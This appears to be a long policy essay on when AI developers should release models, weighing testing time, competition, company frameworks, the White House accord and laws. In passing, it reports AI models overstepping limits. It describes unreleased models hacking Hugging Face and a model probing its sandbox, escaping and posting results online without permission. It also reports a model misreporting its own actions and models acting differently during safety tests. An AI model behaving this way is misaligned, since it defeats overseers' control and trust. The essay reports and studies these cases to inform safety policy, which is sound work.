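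Internal use is also harder for outsiders to restrain, because customers, journalists and rivals can see a release but may not know that a company is running a dangerous test. The developer gets the useful results, while organisations that never agreed to the test bear part of the danger. This makes s low in the stopping rule, so the developer has too little reason to prepare even without competitors.

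One proposal is to let independent auditors watch all internal use. The blogger linch, in *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace*, also suggested that companies record everything their untested models do and always report serious incidents. Records could help a company notice an escape within minutes instead of learning about it from the victim, though they would not prevent the escape.

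### Can a developer stop once it has started?

OpenAI's decisions in August and September show that a leading developer can wait even when rivals are close behind. It delayed Astra, although that model had no direct part in the attack on Hugging Face, and Mowshowitz judged that the delay hurt the company a lot. It then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, and later withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in the same month that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5.

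Stopping was easier than usual because OpenAI could keep selling the first version of Astra while it held back the update. It had GPT-6.2 Astra on the market seven weeks later. Continuing had also become riskier. Fifteen states had demanded that OpenAI preserve its records, Alabama had issued a subpoena, and another escape would have been very hard to defend. OpenAI may have become more cautious because its executives learned from the attack, or because they now expected to face consequences for the next one.

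OpenAI seems to have given employees' concerns more weight after July. In the spring, warnings about monitoring reportedly changed nothing. In September, the company withheld a finished model because its researchers raised concerns. The two cases aren't fully comparable, because the researchers had test results showing faults in a particular model, while the earlier warnings were about how OpenAI ran its tests.

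OpenAI had interrupted internal use at least once without a public scandal, when it paused employees' access to its model for long tasks. It restored limited access only after adding closer monitoring. So the company could interrupt use when it recognised a problem, but in June it had evidence of a problem and failed to recognise how serious it was.

Withholding a model also protects less than it appears to, because thieves could still steal it and staff could still use it. METR pointed out that training is harder to undo than a release, because a company can switch off public access, but the model can be stolen for as long as the company keeps it. For the kind of harm that Hugging Face suffered, the pauses in training and testing mattered more than the decision not to sell GPT-6.1 Astra.

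Several researchers welcomed that decision but disliked how much depended on OpenAI's own judgement. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that outsiders need a way to find out how companies make such choices, and that independent oversight should not depend on a voluntary process. The safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board can in effect halt a release, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns over the company's structure. But that power would not have stopped the July test unless the committee had also used its oversight of model development to intervene earlier. OpenAI's new review rules address the problem more directly because they cover the move from research to staff use.

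In August, the 15 attorneys general made a more drastic request, asking OpenAI to stop its tests of advanced hacking until it could show it could run them responsibly. That would have removed the immediate danger, but it would also have prevented the company from measuring what its next model could do. OpenAI established that Astra had Critical hacking abilities only by testing it further that month.

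## Can early release be the safer choice?

The best argument for early release is that a developer can find some faults only by letting people use a model, just as OpenAI could measure Astra's hacking ability only by running dangerous tests. Delay also deprives people of useful products, and a careless company may lose customers even if no regulator steps in. These arguments justify some early releases, but fewer than developers tend to suggest.

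### Does releasing in steps make AI safer?

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* explains the approach through two views of how AI will develop. If very powerful AI arrived in one sudden jump, developers could only practice for it by treating weaker systems with more caution than they deserved. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that it at first withheld for fear of misuse. It now expects a series of gradual improvements, so it tries to make each system safe by learning from the one before. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because it shows the developer how people misuse a model and gives society time to adapt. Altman likewise promised to learn quickly and correct course in a 2026 statement of principles, according to TechRadar.

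Simple arithmetic supports part of this. Suppose a fault seriously harms one user in 10,000 each week:

| People using the model | Expected cases in a week | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|---|
| 100 testers | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10,000 users | 1 | 63% |
| 100,000 users | 10 | more than 99.9% |
| 100 million users | 10,000 | practically certain |

A hundred testers would almost certainly miss a fault that hurts about one in 10,000 users in the first week, and another month of testing would barely help. A release to 100,000 people would reveal it after about ten cases, but a release to 100 million would hurt 10,000 people in that week. The case for iterative deployment therefore supports limiting the size of the first release more than it supports releasing early.

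Even a large trial can miss a fault. If a fault occurs on average ten times a week among 100,000 trial users, and users report only one case in ten, there is a 37% chance that nobody reports it in a given week. Trusted users are also unlikely to reveal how criminals would misuse a model, and a week-long trial won't detect emotional dependence that takes months to develop.

OpenAI's experience with its model for long tasks is good evidence that limited use can reveal what tests miss. OpenAI built tests from the failures its staff had seen, and found that improving the model's results on them also made it behave more safely in use. The company then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. This work relied on monitored use inside the company and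 didn't require a public release.

The same episode shows how experience with one model can mislead a developer about the next. Earlier models had stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox. The new model spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and posted its results on a public website. A developer judging by the earlier models would have thought the sandbox was strong enough. OpenAI acknowledges in its statement on safety that lessons from earlier models are not definitive for later ones.

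In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz thought the statement was strong given its assumptions but disagreed with several of them. Ijaz reports in *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company Of Altering Its AI Safety* that Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, accused the company of changing its account of its earlier caution. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four steps over nine months, starting with the smallest version, so a company can learn from each step and still take its time.

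Whether society can adapt depends on how far apart the releases are and how much changes between them. Launching one model three weeks early gives people three more weeks to get used to it before the next one arrives. But if the company launches every model three weeks early, the gaps between releases stay the same, and people get no extra time to adapt.

### What does the public lose by waiting?

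The stopping rule can include benefits that people miss during a delay. In the worked example, a developer that counted all the harm tested for 9.2 weeks, but the only cost of delay included was the developer's own $5m a week. If customers would also have gained $5m a week more than they paid, each week of delay costs $10m in total, and the best time to stop testing is after 6.4 weeks. A developer that ignores half the harm and all of its customers' gains also stops after 6.4 weeks, because the two omissions cancel out.

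If customers would gain $20m a week and a fault could do $1bn of damage, the best test lasts 2.8 weeks, and a developer that tests for 6.4 weeks is being too careful. Critics who count only the danger of releasing a model overlook this possibility. However, the result depends heavily on how much damage a fault could do. If it could do $10bn of damage, the best test lasts 12 weeks for the same gain to customers.

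To benefit people, an early release also has to improve on what they already have. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026), so withholding it left customers with the previous Astra for at most seven extra weeks. The new model misreported its own actions more often than its predecessor, which would have made it less valuable to them.

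When waiting to release a system drives customers to a rival, the developer loses much more than the public does. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra became public, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. OpenAI would have lost revenue from any customer who switched, but that customer would still have had a capable model. In the worked example, the rival adds $10m to the developer's weekly cost of delay, but most of that money goes to another company.

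A more convincing case for early release is that new models could help defend against attacks. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that people will need powerful AI to secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents (quoted in Willison, 2026). OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If so, delaying a model could leave hospitals and banks open to attacks it would have helped prevent.

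Pachocki also warned that the need for defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness". Defenders gain most if they get the model before attackers do, so the argument from defence supports giving it to selected security teams first. A general release gives attackers the same help on the same day. In its statement, OpenAI mentions limiting a risky model to trusted users, or releasing tools the model has made while keeping the model private. Either method could provide some of the benefit while testing continues.

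### What if a less careful rival gets there first?

A careful developer may fear that it will lose its customers to a careless rival if it waits to finish testing. Suppose the careful company's model has a 4% risk of a serious fault after full testing and a 12% risk if released early, while the rival's model has a 20% risk. If the careful company finishes testing, it permanently loses all its customers to the rival, and every user faces the 20% risk. If it releases early, it keeps half of them, and the average risk falls to 16%.

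The advantage disappears if the rival responds by hurrying too. If that raises the rival's risk to 28%, the average returns to 20%. The argument also fails if misusing a fault just once could cause a catastrophe, because the number of customers each company has then hardly matters. If the two companies' faults are independent, the chance that at least one model has such a fault is 23% if the careful company waits and 30% if it hurries.

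Every developer can make this argument. Staff know about their own company's precautions but hear mostly about their rivals' accidents, so people at several companies may sincerely believe that theirs is the careful one. If they all release early for this reason, the public gets several rushed models. A company's claim to be more careful would be more credible if it let outsiders compare its tests with its rivals' and promised to delay release if they did too. OpenAI has called for international standards on when development should slow or stop.

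The Israeli news site ynet reports in *עוד בכיר נוטש את OpenAI ומזהיר* that US and Israeli officials have made a similar argument about countries, warning that slowing down only Western laboratories could give authoritarian governments a decisive advantage. The site also reports criticism that this position abandons safety for Silicon Valley's old habit of moving fast and breaking things.

The argument is mainly about how quickly a country develops and uses AI. A company can delay selling a model while its researchers continue to improve it and its government uses it. OpenAI planned to train GPT-6.1 Astra's underlying model further for later versions. A company that spends three extra weeks testing before a launch may therefore lose sales without causing its country to lose a technical lead.

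Pausing training is a larger concession because it also slows research. When OpenAI paused training in August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted the decision with Meta's faster pace.

### Do customers and courts reward care?

Business customers have good reason to avoid some unsafe models. A company that lets an AI agent change its software will not want one that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. GPT-6.1 Astra had these faults, so OpenAI may have protected its sales by holding the model back.

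Customers have less reason to pay for the safety of strangers than for their own. A bank loses nothing directly if its coding assistant could also help someone make a biological weapon. Commercial pressure can therefore raise the share of the harm that a developer counts, but probably not to 100%. In the worked example, a developer that counts half the harm tests for 6.4 weeks, one that counts three quarters tests for 8.1 weeks, and one that counts all of it tests for 9.2 weeks.

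There is little direct evidence that caution makes money. Anthropic's sales have grown quickly while it has promoted itself as a careful company, but its models are also among the most capable, so we can't tell from total revenue which quality customers were paying for. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion less than two months after it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. This suggests that a delay doesn't necessarily deter investors, but the attack on Hugging Face hadn't deterred them either.

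The evidence that poor preparation costs money is somewhat stronger. After the July attack, OpenAI had to rebuild much of the security around its research. Help Net Security reports that meeting the new standards caused significant costs and delays, and that expanded monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. OpenAI had hurried its tests, then lost time repairing the systems it ran them in. It would have needed some of these measures for Astra even without an attack, so haste did not cause all of the added cost.

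Lawsuits could make rushed releases more expensive. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, pointed to civil and criminal liability for rogue agents when he rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown. He also said laboratories should shut down if their experiments had become unsafe. But courts act slowly, often after the managers who chose a launch date have collected their rewards. Liability also deters the largest dangers least, because a company can't pay more than it owns.

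A court order could affect launches more directly than a fine. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and Asianet Newsable reports that the state's attorney general has asked for a temporary ban on releasing new models without outside safety checks. If a court granted this, rushing one model could delay every model after it. The request alone is weak evidence that companies benefit legally from being careful, though it does put OpenAI's future releases at some risk.

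### Why does David Robinson think trial and error is over?

David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models, according to The Indian Express. He resigned after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. Robinson accepted that trial and error had helped OpenAI succeed. But he objected that the method "guarantees periodic failures" and that these failures are becoming larger as models become more capable, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports. He wanted "something much closer to perfection the first time", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

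Robinson wrote that AI laboratories should run like nuclear power plants or busy airports. People Matters quotes him calling for layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning, so that an ordinary human mistake can't lead to disaster. If three independent safeguards each fail one time in ten, all three fail together one time in 1,000. But if they share a weakness that lets one trick defeat all three, they could fail together almost one time in ten.

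OpenAI also says it uses layers of protection, and cites aerospace and nuclear power as models. Five days before Robinson's essay, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out guidelines for the kind of structured, evidence-based arguments about risk that other dangerous industries use. The company called such arguments a goal to work towards, and said they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or reactors because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity.

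Robinson and OpenAI therefore largely agree on what good safety work looks like, but they disagree about how far a company should go before it can do that work. OpenAI's admission seems to support Robinson, because a developer has good reason to give a more capable model less freedom if nobody can yet argue rigorously that the model is safe.

In *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. OpenAI also said it pauses training and holds back models when it needs to slow down. These changes are substantial, but OpenAI made many of them after the July attack, which fits Robinson's complaint that the company strengthens its safeguards only once something has gone wrong.

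Robinson's comparison has a weakness, since the nuclear and aviation industries also learned by trial and error. Tom's Hardware notes that their safety rules resulted from disasters that killed thousands of people. Investigators could study each crash and improve the next aircraft. Robinson argues that AI companies may not get that chance, because an irreversible loss of control over AI would do much more harm than any single meltdown. People disagree about how likely such a loss of control is, but his argument holds even at a small probability if the harm is large enough.

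Robinson also warned that models may recognise a safety test and act differently in real use, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. In that case, even a very long test could not bring a developer close to perfection, and the developer would have to learn some things from real use. His case therefore supports limiting what a new model can reach more strongly than it supports simply testing the model for longer.

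Robinson put most of the blame on culture. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports that he described a company of "extreme confidence" and "perpetual sprints" and thought the problem went deeper than specific rules or new laws. Competition and financial rewards could both have produced such a culture, and people used to sprinting may keep doing so after the original reason has gone.

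### When is a shorter test reasonable?

Releasing a system to learn from its mistakes works well when the harm is small, people notice it quickly and the developer can reverse it, as when a chatbot gives a silly answer about its own name. OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which made the model flatter users, fit these conditions less well because withdrawing it couldn't undo what the model had already told people.

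Even a small mistake can be hard to reverse. When OpenAI's long-task model posted its results online without permission, the company quickly took down the submission. But other people had already seen the method, a faster way to train a small language model, and six successive record-breaking entries in a public contest cited it. This did no obvious harm, but if the model had posted instructions for a weapon, taking them down would have been too late.

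Releasing a system to learn from its failures doesn't work if the first visible failure could be a disaster, such as the system helping someone make a biological weapon. It also doesn't work if a fault stays hidden, as deception may, or if the developer publishes the model's weights and cannot get them back.

A developer can reasonably shorten its testing if the answer to all of these questions is yes:

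1. Has it finished the tests for faults that could kill many people or let the model escape human control? Only tests for lesser faults are safe to cut.
2. Would someone notice a remaining fault within days? This requires monitoring, and a way for outsiders to report harm even if they never used the model.
3. Could the developer stop the model before a fault did serious damage, and repair any damage already done? For some internal work, OpenAI now expects staff to pause a model if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false.
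4. Will the release start with few users and expand only if the results are good? A fixed date for expansion would bring back the original deadline.
5. Would people gain something important that existing models don't offer, and would the gain outweigh the added risk? Sales taken from a rival don't count.
6. Would the developer accept the same evidence from a rival releasing the same model? If not, it is probably relying on trust in itself.

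If any answer is no, the developer should test longer or release the model more narrowly. Outsiders can often answer the first and fourth questions from the system card and the launch announcement. They should not assume the answers to the others are yes if the developer hasn't published enough to tell.

A small update to a coding assistant could be ready for release after a few days of testing if a few hundred customers try it first, it can't act without their approval, and they can restore their old code. Faults would be easy to spot and would do little damage, and the developer could withdraw the update the same day.

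Claude Opus 4.6 is a harder case, because Anthropic released it before Apollo Research could develop better tests for deception. Users might not notice within days that a model is deceptive, so the answer to the second question was at best uncertain. By this standard, Anthropic should have limited the release until Apollo, or someone else, had run those tests.

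## Can rivals be made to wait for each other?

A developer would lose less by testing longer if its rivals had to wait too. Companies have tried to reduce competitive pressure through their own safety frameworks, public calls for a slowdown and an accord with the White House. Governments have added voluntary reviews and some laws. No rule in force in the US or the EU sets a minimum number of days for testing a model before release.

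### What do companies promise if a rival goes ahead?

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to loosen its requirements if a rival releases a comparable system without them. OpenAI writes in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that in this situation "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this line the day after it was published.

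The full clause is stricter than the summary. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released or developed such a system without comparable safeguards. It can then lower its own safeguards only if it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

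The clause covers only safeguards, so OpenAI would still have to evaluate its model. But rivals can influence a release even if OpenAI doesn't use the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already create. The clause's conditions don't apply to this step, so a rival's carelessness could affect the decision without OpenAI announcing an adjustment.

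Google DeepMind made a similar reservation in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, writing that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This reservation is looser than OpenAI's clause because it applies even if no rival has released anything dangerous.

Anthropic used to make a firmer promise. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

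Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Shapero's *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (2026) reports its argument that if careful companies paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies more on published risk reports, outside reviews and industry-wide recommendations, and has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

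### Are these clauses realistic, or do they invite companies to copy the least careful rival?

The best argument for an adjustment clause concerns misuse. If a criminal can already get help with a weapon from a rival's model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent little harm and may block legitimate research.

This reasoning doesn't work for accidents, because each company's model adds its own chance of escaping or doing damage. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule out loosening in such cases, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the condition.

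The requirement to stay more protective than the rival stops two companies from repeatedly undercutting each other, but it still lets the least careful developer set the minimum. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's block 60%. If OpenAI judged that the overall risk would hardly change, the clause would let it drop to 61%. If a newcomer then released an equally capable model that blocked only 20%, OpenAI could drop to 21%.

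A conditional promise can also encourage restraint, as the threat to race does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. An adjustment clause could encourage restraint in a rival that would prefer both companies to be careful, but it wouldn't deter one that intends to hurry anyway.

It also requires companies to know what their rivals are doing, which they often don't. According to the Greek technology site InfoCom, OpenAI said it paused training in September without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI would find it just as hard to confirm that a rival's safeguards were weak enough to justify loosening its own.

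Anthropic's change drew a different criticism. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't keep one. He also reported that many outsiders thought the company had broken its word. In Anthropic's defence, openly withdrawing a promise is more honest than leaving one in place that the company expects to break. But the withdrawal also gave rivals less reason to expect restraint from Anthropic, which makes their own restraint harder to justify.

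Events since then suggest that a framework's wording is a poor predictor of what a company will do. OpenAI paused training and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra while its rivals continued, even though its framework has an adjustment clause. Anthropic no longer promises to pause, but on 30 November it announced that it had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. But both companies chose when to wait, so neither delay shows whether a company would wait when it would rather not, which is when a binding promise matters most.

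OpenAI's clause may change, because the company said in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

### What did the September calls to slow down achieve?

On 12 September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He wanted them to take enough time to make their models safe, and he wanted outside evaluators to confirm that they had. He didn't want them to stop training. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

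They agreed more on the direction than on the method. Amodei proposed that evaluators get the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits on speed, and that governments then try to coordinate worldwide. Altman promised to admit such evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right" and again suggested that companies review each other's models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted an industry standards body that would test models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*.

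Anthropic and OpenAI committed only to admitting the evaluators, which does not by itself slow either company down. But it could make a later agreement easier to keep, as Fudenberg and Koh suggested. An evaluator inside both companies could confirm that each was keeping to the agreed pace without passing its technical secrets to the other.

That works only if rivals trust the evaluators. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1bn over five years. An evaluator that earns $200m a year from a company has a financial reason to avoid upsetting it. Competitors would be more reassured if the fee came from a shared fund and someone other than the company chose the evaluator.

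Musk's idea avoids this problem because rivals would be glad to find faults in each other's models. But they would also have a reason to exaggerate those faults, and they would learn about a competitor's product before its launch.

According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook".

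In late November, OpenAI proposed its own common standards, hours after Amodei published a second essay. Companies would have to show sufficient safeguards before their models passed each of a series of capability thresholds. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI argued common standards would keep careful developers from falling behind. OpenAI did not specify who would enforce the standards.

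OpenAI would also base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. A company's model could therefore pass a dangerous threshold without its score showing it, and a rival could not easily prove that it had.

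### What does the White House accord require?

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks that the two-page document asks developers to set up:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking other systems in unintended ways.
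2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks them.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord sets no limit on speed, no minimum testing time and no penalty for a company that ignores it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

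Each company can also choose its own auditor and methods, because the accord specifies neither, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. One signatory could give its auditor three months and another three days, and both could say they had complied. A company therefore learns little from the accord about whether its rivals will wait.

The accord has still had some effect. OpenAI agreed in November to give METR and three other groups deeper access, partly to fulfil it. The first layer also covers training, so it applies to accidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which rules about release would not cover. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and they accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). If those meetings produced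 a shared list of tests, rivals could at least compare their testing.

### Do any laws or official reviews set a minimum testing time?

Before the accord, the US government had begun asking for early access to models. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate their models before release (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, 2026). An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026).

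The 30 days are a maximum for the government's early access, not a minimum for testing, so a company that hands over its model two days before launch could still be within the limit. The government finished the framework by August but has kept it private, so outsiders can't check whether it contains a stricter rule. Forlini reported that only a select group of companies would know the details (*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). In September, a coalition asked Trump to publish them (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

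These reviews may be less voluntary than they sound. Lawfare reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A company that refuses a review may therefore fear consequences that the order doesn't mention. But secret, case-by-case decisions do little to relieve competitive pressure, because a company can't count on the government to make its rivals wait as well.

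The European Union has clearer rules. Its AI Act requires any developer that offers one of the most capable general-purpose models in the EU, wherever the developer is based, to evaluate the model and reduce serious risks. The code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. Its figure of 20 working days for testing is only a guide, so a signatory can argue that a shorter test was enough. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but it still has to comply with the Act.

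California's law applies to developers of very large models, but its main duties fall on those with more than $500m in annual revenue. These larger companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents. New York's law is similar, and neither law sets a minimum testing time.

Under California's approach, a company could break the law by skipping a test that its own framework promises. But if the framework contains an adjustment clause, the company can legally lower its safeguards by following the clause's conditions. The approach therefore makes companies' promises more credible without ensuring that they are strict, and a company that fears a lawsuit has a reason to promise less.

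| Rule | Minimum testing time | Whom it binds | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | None | Six companies that signed voluntarily | No legal penalty |
| US government reviews | None made public; access up to 30 days before release | Companies that opt in | No penalty made public, but the government has used export controls |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | None fixed; the code gives 20 working days as a guide | The Act binds developers of the most capable models offered in the EU; the code binds only signatories | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15m, whichever is higher |
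| California law | None | Mainly large developers with over $500m in revenue | Up to $1m per violation |
| New York law, from 2027 | None | Large developers | Up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones |

These penalties would probably differ greatly in effect. At Anthropic's third-quarter pace, the European fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $2bn. In the earlier example, where a new model would bring in $130m a week, this equals the sales lost in a delay of almost 16 weeks. California's maximum for one violation equals the sales lost in less than an hour and a half. Even the European fine would deter much less if companies thought they would probably escape it. With a 10% chance of paying, the expected fine would equal the sales lost in only about a week and a half.

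The laws also cover internal use less fully than release. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets the Californian and European requirements. Under the framework, the company assesses the risks of models it has released, but assesses internal models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight.

State laws may not survive in their present form. In January 2026 the US Justice Department created a task force solely to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*. A federal law could also replace state laws with stronger or weaker rules. One draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, includes both independent audits and transparency rules.

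### How much would a fixed minimum help?

Suppose every developer had to test a model for at least 20 working days, or four weeks. In the original worked example, a developer with a rival stopped after 2.0 weeks and left a 12% risk of a serious fault. Four weeks of equally productive testing would cut the risk to 7%.

A legal minimum would also limit the effect of a reward for finishing, because the company could not launch before the four weeks were over, whatever it paid its staff. The developer with both a rival and a reward, which tested for less than a week and left a 16% risk, would also have to reduce that risk to 7%.

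But a law can more easily make a company wait than make it test carefully. If the developer's testing were half as productive during the four weeks, the remaining risk would be 12%, the same as after two weeks of proper testing. Staff who get a bonus for launching would still have a reason to avoid finding problems that could extend the wait.

A minimum testing time would probably also become the usual one. In the example, another week of testing after the first four saves the developer about $9m in expected harm but costs it $15m while the rival remains, so it launches as soon as the law allows. Companies could also begin the required testing period with an unfinished version of the model, as some of o3's testers worked on earlier checkpoints. A good rule would therefore specify which version counts and require a new test after any important change.

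A four-week wait would be too long for a small update to a coding assistant and too short for a model that needs new tests for deception. Regulators could instead require certain evidence, but they would need enough expertise to judge it. A combination seems better, with a short minimum wait for major models and no release until the developer has the evidence.

### What would Amodei's proposed law change?

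Amodei's November essay proposed a waiting period for a different decision. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop its successors, The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports. The wait would not apply to safety work, and a qualified agency could extend it, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

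This waiting period would not by itself stop the company from selling the model. Amodei separately proposes compulsory testing, which would do more to limit early release. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers such as biological misuse and loss of control. Regulators could then block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.

The waiting period addresses competition in research. A company may rush to use a new model in its research because it fears that a rival's model is already helping to build the rival's next one. If both have to wait, neither falls behind the other by waiting. But outsiders can't easily see how a company uses a model internally, so the rule would depend heavily on the evaluators Amodei proposes.

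Some critics think the proposal is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz calls even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate". If he is right, making every company copy them would reduce competitive pressure but still leave the public in too much danger.

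### Would common rules protect the leading companies?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can increase the risks. But he objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei, its chief executive, called for slowing it. Amodei's essay partly supports this criticism, since he wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

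A common waiting period helps whichever company is ahead, because a company two months behind can't catch up by testing for two months less. The rule is meant to prevent that. The public loses a little competition but avoids releases whose main advantage comes from skipping tests.

Fixed costs are a better reason for concern. A required audit that cost $10m would take about 0.015% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its recent pace, but 10% of the revenue of a company that earned $100m. Amodei's law would apply only to frontier companies, and California's revenue threshold has a similar effect. These exemptions protect small companies, but they would also cover a small company that built a very dangerous model. A threshold based on what a model can do, with public funding for small developers' tests, would deal with both problems.

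Secret rules also favour established companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House discussed its review framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other large companies, and that smaller laboratories were unhappy that it stayed private. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* says that companies that were not briefed could face a difficult choice about whether to join. Publishing the requirements would remove this disadvantage without weakening them.

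### What about rivals in other countries?

A national law can bind foreign companies that sell in its market, as the EU's does. It can't stop a foreign company from using a dangerous model in its own country, and it has little power over a foreign developer that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download.

How much this matters depends on the size of the lead. Amodei said American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) put the best Chinese model with downloadable weights about three months behind the best closed models on sale.

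In the worst case, every 90-day wait would delay the next American model by the full 90 days, and a six-month lead would disappear after two generations and a three-month lead after one. The loss could be smaller because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait, and Chinese developers who learn from American models would have less to copy. American companies may also have stronger unreleased models, which a comparison of products on sale leaves out.

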